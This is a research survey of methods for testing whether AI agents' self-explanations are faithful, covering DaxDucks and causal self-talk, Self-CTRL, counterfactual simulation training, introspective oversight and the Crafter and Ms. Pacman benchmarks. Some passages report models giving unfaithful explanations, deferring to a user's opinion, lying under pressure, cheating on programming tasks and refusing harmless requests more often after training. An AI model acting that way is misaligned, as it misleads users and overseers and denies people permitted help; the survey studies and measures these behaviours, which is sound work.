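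Small changes to DaxDucks would make it useless for testing explanations. For example, if the agent could read the tags from the middle room, it would not need to remember anything, and its report could repeat what was in view, as with the agent that sees a whole chessboard.

If the tags never moved, a similar problem would develop more slowly. Once the agent had found all four ducks, its beliefs would be true for the rest of the episode, and researchers could not tell whether it was reporting its beliefs or the facts. If the tags also stayed the same across episodes, the agent could learn a fixed sentence for each instruction and would need no memory.

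The shuffle prevents this by giving the agent false beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) uses the same idea in a grid world, where the simulator sometimes swaps objects while the agent is too far away to see. This design is modelled on the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, in which a child has to predict that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has since moved it. The agents in the grid world reacted to nearby changes and largely ignored those out of sight, as expected if they act on their own beliefs about the world.

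Moving the tags also tests whether an agent can replace a memory, which is a different skill from keeping one. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in corridors of varying length, each with a new cue for which way to turn at the end. One agent, whose memory fades by a fixed rule, succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with one corridor and 3 per cent of episodes with five. An agent with the kind of recurrent memory used in DaxDucks succeeded in every episode, with either one corridor or five. The two agents would have looked about equally good in a test where the cue never changed.

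But constant change can make a task too hard. In another of their tasks, an agent has to find coloured cubes in a grid, and any cube other than the current target may jump to a new place while the agent is walking. All the agents failed every episode of the versions with three cubes, so their movements would have revealed little about what they remembered. In DaxDucks the tags move only between trials, and usually they stay where they are. Shuffling them before every trial would be no better than never shuffling them, because the agent would start each trial with no knowledge to report.

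The test would also fail if the agent's choice of room did not depend on its beliefs. If every duck earned the same reward, the agent could go to whichever was most convenient. An agent that toured the rooms in a fixed order would eventually find the right duck, but its choice of next room would depend only on its place in the tour. The identical ducks and the random starting direction remove some other reasons to prefer one room over another.

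Touching a wrong duck doesn't reduce the agent's reward and returns it to the middle room. After finding the plork in the blue room, the agent might therefore do better to touch it and start a new trial than to walk out and continue searching. This means that touching a wrong duck is not good evidence of a wrong belief. The agent's choice of room is more reliable evidence, because it chooses before it can read the tag.

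### Worlds that explain the right answer

A simulator can also tell the agent why a choice was right or wrong. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used such explanations to help agents learn. Roy and Rabinowitz, two of the three researchers behind DaxDucks, worked on this study.

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to choose the odd one out. In one episode, a single object has horizontal stripes, while colours, shapes and positions come in pairs. The pairs force the agent to compare all four objects, because any three of them would include several that look unique. In the 2D version, the agent sees the whole room as a grid and chooses an object by walking onto it. In the 3D version, built in Unity, the agent has a first-person view, often has to compare objects from memory, and chooses one by grabbing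 it. The objects in this version vary in size instead of shape.

During training, a program writes two kinds of explanation. When the agent is next to an object, or facing it at close range in 3D, the program describes the object: "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses, the program explains the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". For a wrong choice, it lists the features that the object shares with others. Because the program has the full list of objects, it always explains correctly why a choice was right or wrong, but this may not be why the agent made that choice. An agent that picked the striped object by luck would receive the same sentence.

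The agent has to predict these sentences, which it never receives as input, and its errors adjust the network that also chooses its actions. In the Unity room of 2020, Das and colleagues kept the decoder's errors from changing the agent, whereas here the purpose is to change it. The agent gets no explanations during tests.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a harder 2D task with a magic wand. Each episode has four trials, and a hidden rule determines whether colour, shape or texture counts. The first three trials start with no unique object, but the agent can use the wand once per trial to change one feature of one object. If it makes an object unique in colour, picks it and gets a reward, colour must be the feature that counts. In the fourth trial the wand no longer works, a different object is unique in each feature, and the right choice earns ten times the earlier reward. At the easy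 level, the objects all start alike, so the agent can pick the one it has just changed. At the hard level, the features come in pairs, so changing one object makes its former partner unique.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the end of training. With four objects, guessing would score about 25.

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3 | 61.9 |
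| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Magic wand, easy | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Magic wand, hard | 90.5 | 24.6 |

Without explanations, the 2D agents learned to use position and, in part, colour, but hardly learned shape or texture. Agents that predicted explanations did better, and not simply because they had more to predict. Predicting random sentences unrelated to the objects in the room did not help. Agents that predicted sentences that were true of the room but ignored what they were doing learned more slowly in the basic 2D task and did not learn the wand tasks. Learning to reconstruct the camera image, which supplies far more information than a sentence, was not enough either. The benefit disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues gave the agents the explanations as input instead of training the agents to predict them.

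The agents learned to predict the sentences long before they mastered the task. Partway through training, an agent could therefore produce good explanations while still choosing objects poorly, so fluent explanations are weak evidence of competence.

### When several explanations fit

In another experiment, a single object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. An agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three, and its choices would look the same whichever it used. If the agent reported "I chose it for its colour", it would be impossible to check, for the same reason that DaxDucks would fail if all the ducks were in one room.

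Lampinen and colleagues separated the features in the test so that they could tell from an agent's choice which feature it relied on. One object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55.4 per cent of the time, the one with the unique shape 24.2 per cent and the one with the unique texture 15.4 per cent.

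Other agents trained in the same ambiguous world with the same rewards, but their explanations mentioned only one feature. Agents trained to predict explanations about colour chose by colour in 95.5 per cent of tests. The equivalent figures were 87.5 per cent for shape and 86.2 per cent for texture. The rewards favoured no feature over the others, so the explanations must have made the difference. The explanations came first, and the agents' behaviour came to fit them. "It is uniquely striped" gave only one of three equally good reasons for the reward, but agents trained on such explanations came to choose mostly by texture.

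*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same pattern in agents that learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions, without trial and error. They too later chose by whichever feature their training explanations had named.

These experiments show that predicting explanations during training can change an agent's later behaviour. They do not show that the agent's sentences are faithful, because Lampinen and colleagues tested its choices without comparing them to sentences produced at the time. The design also rules out causal faithfulness, because the predicted words, like the decoder's in the Unity room, are never fed back into the agent.

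## Training an agent whose reports steer its own behaviour

In DaxDucks, Roy and colleagues fed an agent's reports back into the agent as input, so that a researcher could change a report and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They call this method *causal self-talk* (CST).

### Five requirements for an explanation method

Most people who build neural networks do not use explanation methods. Roy and colleagues say this is because some methods restrict the network or make it perform worse, and others produce unreliable explanations. They list five properties that a method should have.

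- *Grounded*: the explanations use terms that people already understand, such as the names of rooms. Teaching a network these terms may take extra data.
- *Flexible*: the method can produce explanations in many forms, such as categories, graphs or sentences, and ideally works with any kind of network.
- *Minimally interfering*: the network trains and runs almost as it would without the method. Few people will adopt a method that makes their system worse.
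- *Scalable*: the method works on a network of any size.
- *Faithful*: the explanations describe the network accurately. The highest standard is a causal model of the network, which researchers can check by intervening on it.

The table summarises how Roy and colleagues judged the common approaches in 2022.

| Approach | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Take the network's internal numbers as they are | Minimally interfering, scalable, faithful | Neither grounded nor flexible |
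| Estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output | Minimally interfering, mostly scalable | Inflexible, and some methods are unfaithful |
| Build the network from parts with a known meaning | Grounded, faithful | Interferes with the network; limited flexibility and scalability |
| Take a trained network apart by hand | Minimally interfering, faithful at best | Takes many hours of work for a few neurons; hard to ground |
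| Train a decoder | Grounded, flexible, scalable, minimally interfering | Unfaithful |

Decoders come closest. They lack only faithfulness, because nothing in the agent depends on their output.

Roy and colleagues derive their own method from the requirements. A network's internal numbers mean nothing to a person, so a grounded and flexible explanation has to come from a separate model of the network. Training has to produce this model, because working it out by hand takes too long for the method to scale. To check the model by intervention, a researcher must be able to change it and see the change carry over to the network, so training also has to produce a connection from the model back to the network. The most direct way to get this connection is to feed the model's output into the network as an input.

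### Why feeding the report back changes little

A decoder computes probabilities from the memory state m(t), and the program draws a report z(t) from them. With an ordinary decoder, the agent carries on as if the report did not exist:

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), m(t))

Here f is the network that updates the memory, and x(t+1) is the new observation. In a *re-routed decoder*, the report joins the observation:

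m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

The report can now affect the agent's movements, but the agent doesn't need it. Suppose the memory state encodes that the gavagai is probably in the blue room, and the report names the blue room. At the next step, the network receives both the report and the memory state it came from, which already contains everything in the report.

The report may even be a worse source than the memory state, because the program draws it at random from the decoder's probabilities. At the start of a trial, a well-trained decoder should give the gavagai's old room a probability of 92.5 per cent, so about one report in 13 will name a different room. The memory state stays the same whichever room the report names. An agent that acted on these mistaken reports would walk to the wrong room more often, so training somewhat favours ignoring the report.

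Roy and colleagues compare this to a conversation in which the speaker and the listener are the same person, so the listener already knows everything the speaker could say.

### Taking the memory away

Their solution is to make the listener know less than the speaker. Earlier memory states of the same agent are a convenient source of less informed listeners. At some step t, the program replaces the current memory state m(t) with an earlier one, m(t′), but leaves the report and the new observation as they are:

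m\*(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t′)), where t′ < t

The policy then chooses an action based on m\*(t+1), where the asterisk marks a value that results from the swap. In all their experiments, Roy and colleagues set t′ to 0, so the agent returns to the memory state it had at the start of the episode.

In DaxDucks, a swap at step 1,000 works like this:

1. The agent is in the middle room. Its memory state contains what it has learned about the tags: the dax is in the red room, the gavagai in the blue, the kleeg in the green and the plork in the yellow.
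2. The decoder turns this into a report.
3. The program replaces the memory state with the one from step 0, which contains nothing about where the tags are in this episode.
4. The network combines this blank memory with the report and the new observation, which consists of the camera image and the text "Collect a gavagai."
5. The policy chooses an action from the result.

The image shows the agent where it is, and the text gives it a goal, but only the report contains the gavagai's location. The agent can go straight to the blue room if the network uses the report, but otherwise it has to search the rooms. Training can therefore reward the use of the report, which it could not do while the memory was intact.

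Setting t′ = 0 gives up a lot of training data. An episode of 5,000 steps contains about 12.5 million pairs of a later and an earlier step, each a possible swap, but only about 5,000 of these pairs have the start as the earlier step. However, starting from a blank memory makes the effect of a report easier to measure, because there are no existing beliefs about the tags to compete with the report.

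### Three training targets

The swap makes the report necessary, but the training also has to specify what the agent should do afterwards. Roy and colleagues tried three training targets for this later behaviour.

*CST-RL* uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent to maximise its reward after the swap, measured as E[G(t+1)], the expected discounted return from the next step on.

The swap must happen in the live simulation, because the reward depends on where the agent goes next. At each training step, the program resets the memory with probability 0.03, or about once every 33 steps, and the agent continues from there.

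*CST-MR*, for memory reconstruction, trains the network to rebuild the memory state that the agent would have had without the swap. Its loss is the squared distance between the two states:

L(MR) = ‖ m\*(t+1) − m(t+1) ‖²

The program can simulate the swap on recordings of earlier episodes without collecting new experience. Roy and colleagues did this at every step.

*CST-PD*, for policy distillation, requires the same behaviour but not the same memory. It compares the action probabilities π of the untouched agent with the probabilities π\* that follow from the swap:

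L(PD) = Σ w(k) · KL( π(t+k) ‖ π\*(t+k) ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. The weights w(k) determine how much each later step counts. Roy and colleagues set them all to 1. They cut each recording into blocks of random length, 33 steps on average, and added up the divergences to the end of the block.

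CST-PD and CST-RL can train different behaviour. If an agent remembers where the gavagai is but always looks into the nearest room first, CST-PD would train the reset agent to make the same detour, while CST-RL would train it to go straight to the gavagai. Under CST-RL, the report could therefore guide better behaviour than the agent shows on its own, making it a less accurate explanation. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the success of CST-RL may depend on the task, because in DaxDucks an accurate report also earns the most reward. They regard CST-PD as more directly aimed at faithfulness.

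All three versions also keep training the reports to match the simulator's record of the tags. Without this training, the agent could develop a private code in which "red" means the blue room. The code would still pass information across the swap, but it would mislead anyone reading the reports.

### Two tests

The reports are either *lists*, which cover all four tags, or *sentences*, which cover only the tag in the current instruction. For each form, Roy and colleagues compared the CST agents with two baselines, an ordinary decoder and a re-routed one. They trained five to ten agents per method, and all the agents earned similarly high rewards.

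The test of correlational faithfulness compares the agent's report in the middle room with the outer room it visits next. The score is the probability that the report gave to that room for the instructed tag. If the decoder gave the red room 70 per cent and the agent then goes there, the score is 0.7. When the report is a sentence, the probabilities are the decoder's likelihoods of producing each of the four possible sentences, scaled to add up to 1.

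The program tests causal faithfulness by changing the report. At the start of each trial, it picks a room at random and injects a report that the instructed tag is there. The score is the share of trials in which the agent visits that room next. An agent that ignores the report would still visit it next in 25 per cent of trials by chance.

Roy and colleagues show the scores as bar charts. With lists, the CST agents did about as well as the baselines on the correlational test, so making the reports part of the agent's input did not make them less accurate. On the causal test, the ordinary decoder was bound to fail and the re-routed decoder scored very slightly above chance, while all three CST versions scored far higher.

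When the reports were sentences, only two versions worked. CST-RL again produced a large improvement on the causal test, and CST-PD produced a moderate one. CST-MR either disrupted task learning or failed to make the agent follow its reports.

The near-failure of the re-routed decoder is the most informative of these results. The agent received its own reports at every step from the start of training, yet changing a report hardly affects where the agent goes. Giving the policy access to the reports is not enough, and the training also has to create situations in which the report matters.

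### Four tags or one

Scores were lower for sentences than for lists overall. Roy and colleagues suggest this may be because a list covers all four tags. After a swap, an agent that receives a list recovers its whole map. An agent that receives "The gavagai is in the blue room" can complete the current trial, but it no longer knows where the other three tags are. Three times out of four, the next instruction will name one of them, and the agent must then search two rooms on average to find it, even if it rules out the blue room and no shuffle has taken place. The sentence therefore brings less reward, so CST-RL has less to reinforce.

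The difference probably also explains why CST-MR failed with sentences. The sentence leaves out three tags, so their locations can't be recovered from it, but CST-MR's loss penalises every difference between the rebuilt memory and the original. Training could reduce the loss by making the original memory contain less, but that would damage the agent's performance on the task. Roy and colleagues add that the method may be impractical for agents whose memory is very large or varies in length.

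However, the two forms differ in more than content. The network has to learn to read a sentence word by word, and the sentences come from a larger decoder of a different type. Comparing a list of four tags with a list of one would isolate the effect of content.

Because the program draws the room for each tag separately, a list can wrongly put two tags in the same room. This does no harm when the agent knows where all the tags are. But suppose it has just found the plork in the gavagai's old room. The other three tags could each be in any of the three remaining rooms, so three separate draws would put at least two of them in the same room 21 times out of 27. A single draw also hides how confident the agent was. After a swap, the reset agent sees "red" whether the decoder gave the red room a probability of 34 per cent or 99 per cent.

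### Steering the agent with true reports

If the agent follows injected reports, people should be able to use those reports to help it. Roy and colleagues tested this by measuring how much reward the agent could collect with injected information.

The lower reference point is the agent's reward when the tags are shuffled before every trial, and the upper one is its reward when they are never shuffled. In the test itself, the tags are shuffled before every trial, but the program starts each trial by injecting a true report of where all the tags are, or where the instructed one is. An agent that understands the report can go to the right room at once, while one that ignores it will do no better than the lower reference point.

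The CST agents earned more reward when they received injected reports, and CST-RL used the reports most effectively. This test addresses a weakness of the causal test, which counts only the first room visited. An agent that entered the named room and then wandered about could do well on the causal test, but it would not earn more reward. Roy and colleagues suggest that such an interface could help guide an agent while it learns, or be useful in safety-critical applications.

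However, the injected reports work like instructions, so an agent trained only to obey messages such as "go to the red room" could pass both the causal test and the test of control without explaining its behaviour. The reports are explanations because the agent also produces them itself, in the same vocabulary, and they match its behaviour when nobody interferes. The correlational and causal tests are therefore convincing only together.

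### What the reset costs

The most important limit of the causal test is that Roy and colleagues have to reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode to inject a report effectively. The test therefore shows what the agent does with a report when it has no other information about the tags. In normal operation, the agent's memory is intact and contains the same information, so the agent may rely on its memory and ignore the report, as agent A does in the flat with the kettle.

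Injecting a false report while leaving the memory alone would test whether the agent follows its report or its memory. Because resets go only to the start of the episode, training never prepares the agent for a real conflict between the two. Roy and colleagues consider the reset necessary, which suggests that the agent would usually follow its memory.

Unlike an ordinary decoder, the test still shows that the report contains enough information to produce the right movements from a blank memory, and that the agent's network interprets the word "red" as a person would. The agent behaves like agent B from the kettle example whenever the researcher resets it, and may behave like agent A the rest of the time.

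Resetting the agent to the start of the episode also erases anything its report leaves out, so the report must contain everything the agent needs. In DaxDucks, four locations are enough, because the next image shows the agent where it is. A household robot halfway through making dinner would have to report which ingredients it had used, what was on the stove and what it had said it would do next.

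Roy and colleagues did not test swaps to later memory states, with t′ greater than 0, but they expect these would help. Suppose the program gives the agent its memory from 100 steps ago, before a shuffle. In that memory, the gavagai is in the blue room, but the report places it in the red one. To act well, the network would have to update the gavagai's location and keep its other beliefs. Training an agent on many such swaps might let a researcher edit a single belief in the middle of an episode without erasing anything.

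The method also depends on the simulator's labels. Roy and colleagues leave open how well it would work with few labels, or in unfamiliar situations for which the agent's reports had not been trained.

Finally, the reports cover only beliefs about where things are. A full answer to "Why did you go to the red room?" would also mention the goal, the plan and how the agent expects the world to respond. In DaxDucks, the instruction supplies the goal, so the belief completes the explanation. Roy and colleagues think their method could extend to goals and plans, given suitable training data, but such data would be harder to get because a simulator stores the position of every duck but not what an agent intends.

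### Later work on agents

Causal self-talk appears to have no direct successor in a 3D world, but later work on agents has taken up parts of the idea. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), a program compares an agent's successful and unsuccessful attempts after each round of experience and states the difference as a rule, such as "go right in blue cells" for a maze. The next round of training pushes the policy towards that rule. The rule therefore helps to cause the agent's later behaviour, but it summarises what has earned rewards and doesn't report what the agent believes at a given moment.

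Robots that write a reasoning trace before they act face the same difficulty as the re-routed decoder, because they may be able to choose their actions from the camera image alone. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that supervised training on examples, however good, cannot guarantee that the text influences which action the robot chooses. Movements are a different kind of output from text, so training has to establish a causal link between the two.

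Foutter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a driving model's reasoning traces more faithful. Part of the reward comes from Pinocchio, a critic network trained to score whether a trace fits the model's observations and whether each step follows from the one before. On driving data held out from training, faithfulness was 18 per cent higher than after training on path error, and 4 per cent higher than with a leading alignment method. The critic only scores the trace and never swaps the model's memory or edits its words during training, so it can reward a well-founded trace that has no effect on the driving. In synthetic tests with rare situations, however, the trained model responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative, which suggests that its traces do have some effect on the driving.

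### Language models that learn to match their words

Most training for faithful self-explanation in 2026 uses language models without a simulated body. Without a simulator to supply the ground truth, researchers run the model again and record what it does. They have good reason to intervene in training, because *Truthful or Fabricated?* found that a standard step, teaching a model to produce answers people prefer, can make its explanations less faithful. The reward covers both the answer and how appropriate the explanation seems, and these aims can conflict.

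In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues ask a language model how it behaves in a certain kind of situation and, separately, put it in such a situation. The reward is high if the explanation predicts the behaviour. They can use this reward for *explanation training*, which adjusts what the model says about itself, or for *behaviour training*, which adjusts what it does.

Pres and colleagues' cleanest experiment uses 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The model learned to produce realistic flips for all of them, but learned to state the probability for only 50. For 40 of the others, the researchers then rewarded statements that fitted the model's own flips. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect statements, 0 for statements no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. On these 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the remaining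 10, which were left out of this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62 on the same 10, so training on the model's own flips worked about as well there as training on the true probabilities.

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, described how it handled requests such as those encouraging discrimination. A model from Google used each description to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Before explanation training, Llama refused 36 per cent of these requests. Afterwards it refused 92 per cent, because its descriptions had become more accurate about which requests it refuses.

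Behaviour training reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1 to 10 per cent. It did not make the model's explanations more useful to an observer. Their score, which is the observer's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, was −0.09 before training, −0.29 after behaviour training and 0.81 after explanation training. A negative score means that the explanations misled the observer more than they helped.

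Rewarding consistency also encourages empty explanations. Models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe", which is consistent with almost anything. To discourage this, Pres and colleagues had several copies of the model judge each response from the standpoint of different ethical theories, because the copies agree only when the rule is precise. The problem returned with Qwen3-8B because that model rarely refuses anything, so the training had no refusals to test a rule against. DaxDucks avoids the problem by allowing only four answers per tag, all of them specific.

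Other groups reward models for reporting what influenced their answers. Cheah and colleagues, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or an opinion into a question and record whether the answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that the motive was to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" before "stays late" might change the answer to taking credit. They reward the model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation if the word changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it did not.

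Cheah and colleagues also separated noticing an influence from disclosing it. Models trained on labelled examples became fairly good at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still failed to mention the influence when explaining their answers. Reinforcement learning taught them to mention it, raising the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the type of insertion. Part of this gain may be an artefact. The researchers determined each influence only once, before training, so a model could improve its score by changing its decisions to fit the old labels.

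In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) test whether an outsider can use a model's reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. Their method is also abbreviated to CST, but it doesn't involve self-talk. In a typical case, the question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue's influence, then trains on the new version.

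In one set of logic problems, an observer could identify 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with less than 3 per cent false alarms. One trained model wrote that eating a husband's doughnut was inconsiderate, then that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. The method makes the model's deference to the user visible but does not prevent it.

The improvement was much smaller outside the training conditions. The observer's combined score for hits and correct rejections rose from 34 to 72 per cent for ordinary cues, which argue for an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues that argue against one. For general changes to a question, predictions became about two percentage points more accurate. Training on either cues or general changes did not help with the other. These results make it doubtful that the models have acquired a broad ability to explain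 themselves.

Broader training data may help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated procedure that searches a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts for surprising behaviour. An investigating model then looks for the cause by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and rerunning the target model on each version. The results provide checked answers to questions about why the model acted as it did.

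*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses data from this procedure, among other sources, to train a language model to act as an observer as well as the assistant that talks to the user. The observer answers questions about the assistant. In one exercise, the assistant receives a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to work out from the response what shaped it. In others, the observer predicts how the assistant will respond to a prompt or to an edited version of it.

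The researchers then tested the observer on problems it had not been trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. They measured the probability that the observer rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer scored 0.907 on average, compared with 0.776 for simply asking the assistant and 0.828 for having another, more capable model read the conversation. Training the assistant itself to answer such questions scored 0.877, so giving the job to a separate role helped.

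Two larger models that were trained on the same data but did not share the assistant's network scored only 0.684 and 0.647. *Introspective Oversight* treats this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outside models lack. However, both of these models did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so their low scores may have other causes. Other experiments have found no advantage. After training on the same data, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did.

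In Roy and colleagues' terms, the observer is closer to an ordinary decoder than to causal self-talk. The program keeps the observer's answers out of the assistant's context, so changing an answer cannot change what the assistant does next. The same applies to Self-CTRL, where the model states its rule in one conversation and acts in another without seeing the rule. Both kinds of training can make words and behaviour agree, but neither lets a researcher edit a report and immediately test whether the behaviour follows.

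## Agents trained to have known goals

DaxDucks tests only reports of beliefs. Simulators do not record agents' goals, so to test explanations of goals, researchers can give an agent a known goal by choosing its reward, then check whether an explanation of the trained agent identifies that goal. Using several agents with different goals in the same world makes the test stricter, because a generic explanation that would fit any sensible agent cannot be right about all of them.

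The main experiments of this kind use two-dimensional games. Outside systems analyse the trained agents and produce the explanations, so the experiments don't test whether agents can explain their own behaviour.

### Three policies in one game

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers wood, stone and iron, makes tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker's reward emphasises achievements related to finding diamonds, the Item Hoarder's grows with its inventory, and the Pacifist's falls when it attacks monsters.

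These policies take as input a list of facts about the nearby map, the inventory and the player's condition, rather than a camera image. Researchers can change these facts through 104 named features. In *state editing*, a researcher changes some of these features and runs the policy again to see which action it picks. The policies have no memory state, so the edited input is their only information about the situation.

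The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of a policy, a moment in the game and a question. There are ten "why" questions, such as why the policy makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, and eleven "what if" questions, such as whether it would change its plan if it knew where a diamond was. Ten more are about when the policy would do something, such as sleep, and ten are about its plans. Many questions recur with all three policies. In one example, two policies face the same situation and choose the same action for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain both.

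### Scoring one explanation

The benchmark scores an explanation by its simulation accuracy, the share of predictions based on it that are correct. Suppose an agent is beside a crafting table, with wood and stone in its inventory and iron visible to its right. It makes a stone pickaxe, which it needs to mine iron. The explanation is that it made the pickaxe to gather iron, and that it ignores monsters while making tools.

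The evaluator, a language model, draws five predictions from this explanation. A program checks each one by editing the situation and running the policy. The table is an example with invented predictions and results.

| Edit | Predicted action | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the iron | Step left to explore | Make the pickaxe |
| Add a stone pickaxe to the inventory | Step right, towards the iron | Step right |
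| Add the pickaxe and put the iron directly in front | Mine the iron | Mine the iron |
| Put a zombie next to the player | Make the pickaxe | Make the pickaxe |
| Take away the stone | Step left, towards more stone | Step down, towards water |

Three of the five predictions are correct, so the explanation scores 0.6. The evaluator cannot raise the score by approving of the explanation, because the policy's actions determine which predictions are correct.

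The first edit tests the main claim. The policy makes the pickaxe even without the iron, so the iron in view was not necessary for the decision. But the policy might still have iron as a goal, if it learned in training that a pickaxe is useful later wherever the iron turns out to be. State editing changes what the policy observes but not its goal, which comes from training. To vary the goal, researchers have to put a policy trained on a different reward in the same situation.

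### Testing claims before making them

Kim and colleagues also propose Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a method for writing better explanations. A language model first drafts an explanation using four tools. One estimates how much each feature contributed to the decision, and another picks out the most important moments of the episode. Both rely on approximations that can mislead. A third tool edits the state, and a fourth searches for changes that make the policy act differently. These two get their results by running the policy itself.

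The model then splits its draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy, with up to three tests per claim. For the claim about iron, it might remove the iron, as in the first row of the table. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, the model treats the claim as refuted and drops or rewrites it. It keeps claims that pass their tests and leaves out or qualifies those with unclear results.

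The next table compares this method with the alternatives. The fluency score is a language model's rating of how well written the explanation is.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Unedited output of three analysis tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sequence of steps, no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
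| The same, with reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the policy (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfect prose, but its explanations led to the worst predictions. The unedited tool output, which is hard to read, scored highest among the alternatives to FAX. FAX scored more than twice as high as that output, and did best on "why" questions (0.54) and worst on questions about when the policy would do something (0.35).

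The row for reflection matters because FAX gives the model a second chance to write its explanation, and that alone might have improved it. In the reflection version, the model reconsidered the same drafts without running the policy. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions together, explanations with tested claims reached 0.40, while both the reflected versions and the original drafts stayed at 0.18. Testing beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. It used about 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 14,900 for the same steps without testing.

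Two doubts remain about the size of the gain. Kim and colleagues did not give a model the same number of extra runs of the policy without tying them to particular claims, so some of the improvement may come from having more information. The benchmark also scores explanations with the same editing tool that FAX uses to write them. If an explanation reports the result of an edit, the evaluator can copy that result as its prediction. In a companion experiment with medical, criminal-justice and credit data, a copied prediction counted only 0.3 times as much as a normal one, but the Crafter score weights all predictions equally.

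The companion experiment also shows the value of unusual goals. A language model without tools scored 0.74 on explanations of classifiers it had never queried, while random explanations would score about 0.5. General knowledge is enough to guess, for instance, that a higher glucose level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score fell, while FAX's hardly changed. A high score on a familiar task may therefore reflect the language model's prior knowledge.

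### Why 0.46 is not a share of true statements

The score counts predictions, and an evaluator may draw several from one statement and none from another, so 0.46 does not mean that 46 per cent of the statements in an explanation are true. In the pickaxe example, the second and third predictions both follow from the claim about iron, and both succeed even though the first casts doubt on that claim. The fifth fails because the policy needs water, but this does not make the explanation false.

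The score also depends on the evaluator's skill. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 instead of 0.46, although it still came first. The score fell because the smaller model was worse at working out what the policy would do, not because the explanations were less true. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people could make better predictions with these explanations.

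The tests also differ in difficulty because each explanation is tested on its own claims. "It drinks when it is thirsty and next to water" leads to easy predictions. "It builds up its tools until it can reach a diamond" covers much more of the policy's behaviour, but the evaluator has to name the exact next action in some intermediate situation. A cautious explanation can therefore outscore a more useful one. Kim and colleagues report a separate rating of how informative each explanation is, and FAX matched or beat the alternatives on it. They acknowledge that this does not fully correct for difficulty, and suggest also testing every explanation on a fixed set of edited situations.

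### Can people recognise the goal?

A user may care more about what an agent is trying to achieve than about what it will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them, because ratings of confidence or understanding measure only opinions.

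In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill it ate and each ghost it caught. The third earned half a point for every time step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every time step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

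They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked them to choose its goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The first kind was a video of the agent playing from a similar situation during its training. The second was a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence describing its next action, and the fourth was an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct. The last two columns combine the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

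| Explanation | Correct, all answers | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Highlighted image | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

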